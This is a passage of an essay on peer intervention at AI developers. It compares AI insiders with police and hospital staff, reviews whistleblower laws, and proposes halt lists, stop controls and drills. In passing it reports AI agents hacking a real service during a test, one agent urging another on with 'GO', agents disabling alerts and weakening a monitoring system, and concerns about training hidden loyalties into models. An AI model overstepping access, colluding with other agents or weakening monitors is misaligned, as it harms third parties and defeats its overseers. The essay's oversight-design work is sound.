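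| Time available | Seconds or minutes | Usually days or months | Can gather evidence and allies, but can also put it off |
| Standard to apply | Decades of court rulings on force | New laws, company policy and disputed expert judgment | May be sincere and still lose the argument |
| Contact with the colleague | Within arm's reach | Chat, meetings and code review | Cannot use touch, but may be able to block a change |
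| What the witness may lose | Backup, a career and a pension | A job, equity and the freedom to talk about it | Faces less physical danger and may still lose a great deal of money |

Ambiguity is probably the greatest obstacle. Bystanders with no police training could see that George Floyd was dying. OpenAI's on-call staff, by contrast, were watching agents hack during a hacking test and had to judge whether they had gone too far. The staff were more like an officer who arrives mid-struggle and does not know whether the suspect has a weapon. Practicing what to say to a colleague, as ABLE has officers do, helps only after the witness has made that judgment.

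Insiders at AI developers usually have far more time to act than police officers do. The break-in at Hugging Face came about six weeks after the first sighting of the message board and two weeks after the decision not to stop the test. An engineer in that position could have thought about it overnight, asked a specialist, or found a colleague to join him in raising it. But a long interval also gives everyone repeated chances to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, having more witnesses mainly delayed help, and at an AI developer a delay of days can go unnoticed.

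The law also gives police officers a clearer standard, since nobody disputes that an officer should stop a colleague from beating a handcuffed man if he can. Employees of AI developers have no comparable general duty. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A manager who passes off an old test result as new may therefore be breaking the law. But a manager who cuts a test short may be following the company's rules, and a colleague who objects is then disputing the manager's judgment.

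One advantage of working through chat and code review is that many software teams require a second person to approve a change before it takes effect, so a reviewer can stop a colleague by withholding approval. Police officers have no such power over a colleague's use of a baton. However, an executive may be able to find a different reviewer, and a reviewer may approve a long change without reading all of it.

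Written objections also leave a record, which ABLE's interventions often do not. The New York Times could see how OpenAI's executives had replied to their employees because the exchange took place by email. A record helps an insider prove later that he spoke up, but it may make colleagues more defensive, since their replies could turn up in an investigation. An insider who wants to raise a concern privately, as an officer might with a partner, may have to phone the colleague instead.

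An insider at an AI company who annoys a colleague usually doesn't have to worry, as a police officer might, that nobody will come when he calls for help. He may also find another job more easily than a fired officer can. But his shares in the company give him a financial stake in its success, and so in meeting a deadline that he might have to delay. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped these terms in May 2024, after Vox reported them. Cariol Horne lost her police pension for years after she intervened in Buffalo, and an insider facing OpenAI's terms might have feared a similar loss just for talking about what he had seen.

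### Laws and policies that protect insiders

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law written most directly to protect AI employees who report dangers. It forbids frontier developers, which train the models that require the most computing power, to punish certain employees for disclosing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on their reports.

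The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a disabled safeguard may not qualify. It covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or another protected employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Some internal warnings are therefore protected, possibly including emails like those sent to OpenAI's executives. But most peer intervention begins with a question to a colleague of equal rank, which the law does not cover if that colleague lacks such authority.

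An older California law protects employees more broadly, covering anyone who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or a superior, or who refuses to take part in illegal activity. It would help a researcher who refused an unlawful order, but he would first need to show that the order was unlawful. No statute mentions hidden loyalties, so he might have to rely on laws about fraud or computer crime.

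In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current staff, former employees, contractors and people who help someone report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A worker can also go straight to the authorities. If the company later penalizes the worker, it must prove that it had another reason.

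The directive protects a wider range of people than SB 53, but a worker still needs reasonable grounds to believe he is reporting a breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI never meant to release it. If so, an employee worried about a similar model might have no breach of those rules to report, even though internal models can do serious damage before release.

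The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in American law. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report security lapses, violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. People who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make workers sign these rights away. Without it, protection outside California depends heavily on the state and on whether the reported conduct is already illegal.

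Company policies add to these laws but are harder to enforce from outside. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that bans retaliation and provides an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, to let staff report violations anonymously. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind employees are covered by Google's code of conduct, which prohibits retaliation and encourages people to speak up, but is a general code for the whole company.

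Most of these protections apply when somebody discloses a problem and help much less when somebody acts to stop it. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent has escaped from its test environment, so he cuts off its access, ruining a week of a colleague's work, and then tells his manager why. The law may protect what he told the manager, but the company can argue that it is disciplining him for interfering with the test. Buffalo's police department made a similar argument about Horne. A clear rule on who may stop a test would protect the engineer better than a ban on retaliation, because he would not have to win an argument about his motives.

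A dispute over motives can last for years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent its board a memo warning that the company was not doing enough to keep foreign governments from stealing its technology. OpenAI later fired him, citing a leak of internal information. According to Cyber Daily, he believes the dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI denies that his warnings led to it. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

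### Evidence from hospitals

Neither company's published response to the 2026 incidents includes a course like ABLE. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and incident response. Anthropic's changes are mainly stronger isolation, automated monitoring, better training exercises and rules for outside testers. These measures might prevent more harm than a class would, but they don't prepare an employee to tell an executive that a test should wait.

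Hospitals have more experience with that kind of conversation, and they can measure the results. In a Michigan project, Peter Pronovost and colleagues gave intensive care units a short list of precautions for inserting a catheter into a large vein, such as washing hands and covering the patient with sterile drapes. Staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. In 2006, Pronovost and colleagues reported that within 18 months the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use.

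The list made it easier to intervene. A nurse could see that a doctor had not put on a gown, so she did not need to judge whether he was careless or tired. The hospital had also decided in advance that she was right to stop him. Such a list removes much of the ambiguity that AI insiders face, at least for tasks that people can write down beforehand, such as confirming that a test environment has no internet connection.

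The Michigan hospitals introduced several changes together and had no comparison group, so their result does not show how much the power to stop a doctor contributed. England tried a similar program in stages, and Julian Bion and colleagues found in 2013 that infections were already falling in hospitals that had not yet begun it, much as police use of force in Baltimore was falling before EPIC.

A randomized experiment that Daniel Raemer and colleagues reported in 2016 tested training in speaking up by itself, with less encouraging results. Some practicing anesthesiologists attended a workshop on challenging colleagues, and then all the participants faced situations in a simulated operation that called for a challenge. The workshop did not significantly improve how they responded. It was less training than ABLE's full day, but the study measured behavior, while most police studies measured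 opinions. Together, the hospital studies give AI developers more reason to write rules for when work must stop than to expect much from a talk encouraging people to speak up.

### Fewer colleagues to witness a decision

The comparison with policing assumes that a human colleague is present, but AI developers are handing over a growing share of their work to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise that work. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it measures tasks, not how many people know about a decision, but the direction is clear. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company had said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it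 adopted.

The effect on intervention depends on how many people remain. In Darley and Latané's experiment, a victim was eventually about as likely to get help with one witness as with five. Going from five colleagues to one might therefore make intervention only slightly less likely, provided that the one who remains understands what he sees, but removing him too would leave nobody to intervene. A lone supervisor of many agents may see only a summary of their work, whereas an engineer who writes the code himself is more likely to notice that something is wrong.

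This matters most when the order is to give a model hidden loyalties. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research by Davidson and colleagues, notes that even dictators now rely on other people to stay in power. Today, an executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would probably need help from several researchers, any of whom might refuse, warn the others or go to the authorities. If AI agents could do the work, he would need fewer people, perhaps only ones he had chosen for their loyalty to him. Training the remaining staff in peer intervention would not restore the check that came from needing more people.

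Agents might take over part of the witness's role, but their record so far is mixed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the newest of the three models concluded that its target was real and stopped on its own. An older model also recognized that it had reached a real system but continued. During the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI agent paused after noting in its written reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. An agent built to object would need to withstand pressure from other agents as well as from people.

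AI agents have also interfered with monitoring. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI found agents doing this to an internal system during two coding tasks and had no satisfying explanation. This is a danger for insiders because a safeguard may disappear without any colleague having made a decision they could question.

Automated monitors can read far more than any employee, and fatigue and career concerns don't affect them. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that is a judgment in hindsight about monitors it improved after studying the incident. On June 27, a monitoring tool worked as intended, but people let the test continue. Someone has to take the alert seriously and have the authority to stop the work, even when an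 executive wants it finished.

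## Designing a peer-intervention program for an AI developer

A developer would need to do more than buy ABLE and change the examples, because its staff mostly face ambiguous risks and make decisions more slowly than police officers do. The program proposed below draws mainly on the police evidence, with some from hospitals and industrial safety, and no AI developer has tested it. It suits a firm of a few thousand people whose board can overrule the chief executive. The firm should design the six steps in order but announce them together, because an engineer who learns to object before anyone has promised to protect her bears all the risk of objecting.

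### Step 1: List what anyone may halt on sight

Any employee or contractor could pause the following, unless a register that staff can search shows an approved exception:

- a training run or test in which an agent uses tools while the required monitoring is off
- an agent's use of internet access or passwords that its test plan does not include
- a run that continues after a severe alert nobody has cleared in the time allowed
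- publication of a safety result for a model that the test did not cover
- a transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of approved storage
- training that gives a model a hidden loyalty, or removal of a test that could reveal one

A colleague can check most of these facts in minutes, and a pause does little damage compared with the harm it might prevent. The colleague needs to check the register even for hidden loyalties, because safety researchers sometimes build deceptive models to learn how to detect them. Halting means pausing the work and saving its state, and someone outside the team decides when it restarts.

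Staff would use normal channels for all other disagreements, such as how long a test should run, when to release a model and who may buy it. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) describes a letter on military uses of AI signed by more than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI. An employee may care more about military use than about any item on the list, but stopping a colleague's training run is the wrong way to settle the question.

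A longer list of reasons to halt work would catch more dangers but cause more needless halts. A short one is easier to remember under pressure, which seems more important at first. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff didn't shut the run down until about two and a half hours later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run had not stopped automatically as expected, and this caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped." OpenAI has since built a central control that can end a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Staff still have to know who may give that instruction, and OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

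A list may also fail because people want to finish their work. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, describe three months of observation at a water utility. Repair crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to a better-equipped crew, and saw this as getting the job done properly. Safety procedures made crews consider stopping but seldom led them to do it, because the next crew would face the same obstacle. The researcher went out with only six repair crews, and their work is very different from training a model. Still, a developer could pair each item on the list with another way to finish the work, such as spare computing capacity with monitoring already on.

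### Step 2: Have executives give permission in advance

The chief executive and every research lead would tell their staff which acts they want stopped, even if they ordered those acts themselves. A lead might say, "If I tell you to run this without monitoring, pause it and call the safety desk." A specific request like this covers fewer situations than a general invitation to speak up, but it makes a clearer commitment that staff can hold the lead to.

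The firm also has to decide whether an executive may overrule a halt. He may know of a good reason for the work to continue, and he answers to the board for delays. But if he can cancel any halt by himself, employees can't rely on his permission to stop work when they most need it. The firm could compromise by requiring a second signature from a head of safety whom he cannot dismiss alone, with a board member settling any disagreement within 24 hours. A mistaken halt would then delay the work by about a day at most.

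Executives should sign this commitment, but staff should not have to. Many industrial firms ask workers to pledge that they will stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues point out that such pledges also create a duty, which a firm can use to blame workers after an accident.

New staff need to hear about the permission on their first day, from their own manager. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, lists being new to the job or crew, intimidation and peer pressure among the reasons workers do not use their authority to stop work. Managers also need practice at being challenged. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* describes a simulated medical emergency after which team leaders discussed how they had affected whether others spoke up. Research leads could do the same after a staged mistake.

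### Step 3: Teach the responses in the team's own tools

ABLE's four levels of response adapt fairly easily to software work. Staff would choose a level based on urgency, and could start with a pause when the act is on the list.

| Response | Where | Example | Reason to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Code review or a private message | "This gives the agent write access to the package server. Does the test need it?" | No reply by the stated time, or a reply that avoids the question |
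| Written objection | The project's shared thread | "The biology test covered last month's model. We need to rerun it before we publish." | The owner goes ahead anyway |
| Pause | The review system or the run's stop control | "I've paused the run and saved its state. The safety desk decides on the restart." | Somebody restarts it or works around it |
| Escalation | A call to a named person, with a named deputy | "Someone restarted a paused run without approval. I need you to stop it." | That person is involved or does not answer |

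Trainers would have to choose how blunt to make these examples. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, medical teams faced a simulated case in which the leader was making poor decisions. Junior members mostly hinted or said nothing, and the main reason they gave was that the patient was awake and could hear. The study therefore questions training that teaches only direct challenges. In a developer's office, a private message can spare a colleague's pride, but a tactful hint is easy to miss among 40 comments on a code change. A private question should therefore include a deadline for an answer.

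Objections should also be concrete. Georgetown Law's 2024 refresher teaches officers to say what they see and then what each person should do about it. It cites a study by Jaclyn Jensen and Jana Raver of more than 3,400 people, who were less likely to intervene against rudeness at work when they were unsure whether it had hurt anyone. AI insiders are often unsure whether anyone has been hurt, so an objection that names a fact, a rule and a next action may help the objector's colleagues as much as the objector.

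The case for long courses is weak. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, a 2014 review, found two studies in which young doctors spoke up more after training, and three that showed only that more participants felt able to speak up. Havinga and colleagues write that crew resource management, the airline training that taught junior crew to assert themselves, has made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises but has not been shown to improve safety overall. A developer could sensibly start with half a day of practice on its own tools, followed by occasional drills. If money is short, it should fund the stop control and the list before the class.

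### Step 4: Protect interveners' pay, equity and projects

According to the magazine Safety+Health, American workers who refuse dangerous work assigned to them have more legal protection than those who stop the work of others. The firm would have to fill that gap in its employment contracts, which it cannot rewrite as easily as a handbook. The contract could make these promises:

- Nobody faces discipline for halting a listed act in good faith, even by mistake.
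- For two years afterwards, the firm may not dismiss or demote the intervener, cut her equity or move her off a project until a reviewer who answers to the board has agreed.
- Her shares keep vesting, meaning that she goes on earning them, while that review lasts.
- The lost time does not count against her or her team at the next performance review.

Equity needs its own clause. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* observes that most OpenAI staff are employed at will and could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them.

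The proposal gives people who stop work immunity only for the halt and has someone independent check everything that follows. An expert quoted by SHRM wants them to have immunity from all negative repercussions. That rule would be simple to explain, but an employee expecting a bad review could use it to make himself hard to fire by pausing a run.

A recent dispute shows why the check should be independent. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most of their former colleagues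 probably cannot either, so the dismissals may discourage objections even if OpenAI had good grounds. A reviewer with access to the files could check whether the company had treated similar conduct by other employees the same way, and tell staff the answer.

### Step 5: Review the cases in which nobody spoke

After any serious incident, reviewers would first use the logs to list everyone who had opened the alert, read the thread or approved the change. They would ask each person what he saw, what he thought it meant, whom he told and what would have made it easier to act. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, found that stopping work depends on procedures, technology and social pressure as well as individual willingness, so reviewers who asked only who lacked courage would miss most of these factors.

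The firm must then decide whether to punish silence. If it never does, keeping quiet remains the safest choice for an employee's career. If it often does, people will say they saw nothing, as ABLE's rule may tempt police officers to do, and ambiguous warnings will look obvious in hindsight. The firm could reduce the temptation to deny seeing anything by promising not to discipline anyone who comes forward within two weeks and tells the truth about keeping quiet. It would still punish lying, deleting records and telling staff not to raise a problem. This would let some timid people off lightly, but the firm would learn which warnings its staff are missing.

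### Step 6: Decide what must leave a record

As with police reporting rules, recording every intervention could discourage people from speaking up early. The board would also receive so many questions from code review that it would miss the important entries.

But if no one keeps a record, management decides what anyone else learns. According to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the agents' activity for weeks. A record would also show the board when one executive keeps overruling people.

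Under the proposal, the firm keeps a formal record only when somebody uses authority. Questions stay informal, and so do objections that the owner accepts. The firm records every halt, restart, escalation and approved exception, and every case in which a manager overrules an objection about a listed act. Each entry gives the times of the first warning and the challenge, the decision, the reason for it and who made it. Nobody can edit an entry afterwards.

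A committee of the board would see every entry in the log. Regulators would receive yearly counts and could inspect the full log with interveners' names removed. Giving regulators access seems justified because directors may share the company's interest in meeting a deadline. Access may also lead managers to press staff not to halt anything, but the firm can punish managers who do this. The firm could test whether the log discourages people from speaking up by introducing it in half its teams first and comparing how often each half raises questions.

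### A run with its monitoring switched off

Suppose a team must deliver results by nine tomorrow morning. At 9:40 p.m., an engineer notices that half an hour ago the research lead turned off monitoring on a training run in which agents use software tools. OpenAI requires monitoring for all such training of its more capable models, and at a firm with the same rule, turning it off would be on the list. The lead has an obvious motive, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

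The engineer takes two minutes to confirm that the monitoring is off, that the agents have tools and that the register shows no exception. Then she messages the lead: "Monitoring went off on the tool-use run at 9:10, and I can't find an exception. Is there one? If not, I'll pause the run at 9:50 and help you restart it with monitoring on." If she sees an agent trying to access anything outside the test before then, she pauses the run immediately.

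She names the deadline before the argument starts because choosing one later will be harder. Georgetown's refresher points out that in Milgram's experiment, four out of five subjects who continued after the victim demanded to be let out went on to the highest shock. Those subjects may have been the most obedient to begin with, but an engineer who lets one deadline pass will probably find the next one easier to ignore.

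The lead could answer in several ways.

| The lead's reply | The engineer's answer |
|---|---|
| "It's approved." | "Good. Who signed it? I'll ask them to add it to the register now." |
| "It's one night, and we're out of time." | "Then let's keep monitoring on and deliver the main results at nine. The rest can follow by late morning." |
| "The monitor keeps raising false alarms." | "I'll get the monitoring team on the phone. The run waits until they've looked." |
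| "You'll be the one who sank this release." | "The pause is my decision, and I'll put that in the log." |
| "The chief executive knows about it." | "Then he and the head of safety can both sign the exception." |

Her offer to deliver the main results on time gives the lead another way to finish the job, which the water utility's crews also had. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the time as well as to the computing, the remaining eleven hours of work would take about thirteen, so the last results would be roughly two hours late.

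At 9:50, no exception has been approved, so she pauses the run, saves its state and calls the safety desk. She does not delete anything, lock the lead out or copy files outside the company. The duty officer checks her facts, because she may have misread the screen and nobody should have to rely on one person's judgment. If the lead restarts the run without monitoring, she lets the duty officer end the job through the central control.

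Suppose the chief executive phones her and says, "I approved this. Turn it back on." She answers, "I can't approve the restart. The head of safety can, and she's on call." The head of safety may agree to an exception, perhaps with the agents' tools disabled, and the run continues with both names in the register. If she refuses, the run stays paused while a board member decides. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model at OpenAI needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board may oversee such decisions. To handle a case like this one, a committee also needs a member who can be reached at ten at night.

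If the chief executive orders other staff to restart the run before the board has decided, peer intervention has reached its limit. The staff can refuse, and the engineer can report him to the board and, where the law protects her, to the authorities. If the board backs him, the log will at least record that the directors accepted the risk. An engineer should not sabotage the run, however sure she is that she is right. A chief executive who controls his board could abolish the program, and only an outside body with legal powers could stop him.

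### How the program could fail

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training serves as publicity | The firm advertises attendance, but a year passes without a recorded challenge to anyone senior | Publish yearly counts of halts and overrulings, and have an outsider run the drills |
| False alarms and needless halts | Staff reverse most pauses within minutes and approve restarts without reading the reason | Rewrite the item or repair the tool behind the alarms, and do not blame the people who paused |
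| Employees present policy disputes as emergencies | The stated reason names no listed act, and pauses cluster before controversial releases | Restart the work at once, and give the objector a date, a decision-maker and a written answer |
| The program belongs to the person it should restrain | The chief executive sets the coordinator's pay, or complaints about executives go to their subordinates | Have a board committee appoint and dismiss the coordinator, and use an outside investigator for executives |

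A firm should expect many false alarms. If a pause costs *C*, a serious incident costs *H*, and *p* is the chance that the pause prevents one, the pause is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of $50,000 for a pause and $10 million for an incident, the pause is worthwhile if that chance is above one in 200. The program could then pay for itself even if most pauses were unnecessary. But the formula leaves out the effect of false alarms on reviewers' attention, so the firm should fix whatever causes repeated alarms before reviewers start dismissing real ones, as some did at Anthropic.

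If no one challenges senior staff for a year, the leads may have behaved well, or their colleagues may have been afraid to challenge them. Drills would help the developer tell which.

Ownership is the hardest problem for employees to fix. Transformer criticized OpenAI for running its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI has since updated its policy, so this arrangement may have changed. Employees of any developer could check who receives complaints about the chief executive and who can fire the recipient.

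### What a firm could measure

An AI developer could run **staged drills** modeled on a hospital experiment. Schmutz, Grande and Sax describe the experiment in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting* of a European medical-simulation society (2022). Anesthesia teams twice anesthetized a dummy patient while a doctor who was in on the plan deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between the two rounds, every team learned about hygiene, but only some also practiced speaking up. In the developer's version, a senior researcher could switch off monitoring on a harmless dummy run to see whether a colleague objects. Staff would know that drills happen but not when, and managers would not see individual results.

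Participants in such drills can feel real pressure from rank. In *Facing hierarchy*, trainee obstetricians felt it even though the "supervisor" was a senior trainee they knew. They also missed having a charge nurse to turn to for support, so a developer's drill should include a safety desk that responds when participants contact it. Unconvincing acting can make the results look better than they should. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing doctors were dismissive when they should have been commanding, which may have made it easier for students to object. *Maybe I'm not that approachable* makes no claim about how closely its participants' actions matched their real practice. A poor result in a drill is therefore more informative than a good one.

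The log would show how long it took to get from the first warning to the first challenge, and from that challenge to the halt. The firm should track these two intervals separately. A long first interval suggests that people did not notice the problem or did not dare to speak up, while a long second one suggests that they spoke up and nobody acted. The firm should also look at the slowest cases, because an average could hide a warning that went unread for a month.

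An AI developer could track how often leads accept challenges from peers and from juniors. If they accept 80 percent from peers and 40 percent from juniors, staff are probably right to think that rank matters. But juniors may raise different problems, and some challenges deserve rejection. Drills allow a fairer comparison, because the firm can choose at random whether a peer or a director commits the same staged breach, then compare how often staff challenge each. With 40 drills of each kind, the firm would have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as 80 percent against 50. A small firm would need several years to run that many drills.

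Two years after a halt, somebody outside the human-resources department would compare interveners' pay, new equity, promotions, assignments and departures with those of colleagues who had the same role, level and performance rating before the halt. There may be only 20 or 30 interveners, too few for reliable statistics, so the board committee should also read the file of each one who has left and offer that person a private conversation. Current staff will hear how interveners fared anyway, and the next engineer who finds the monitoring off will probably have those careers in mind.
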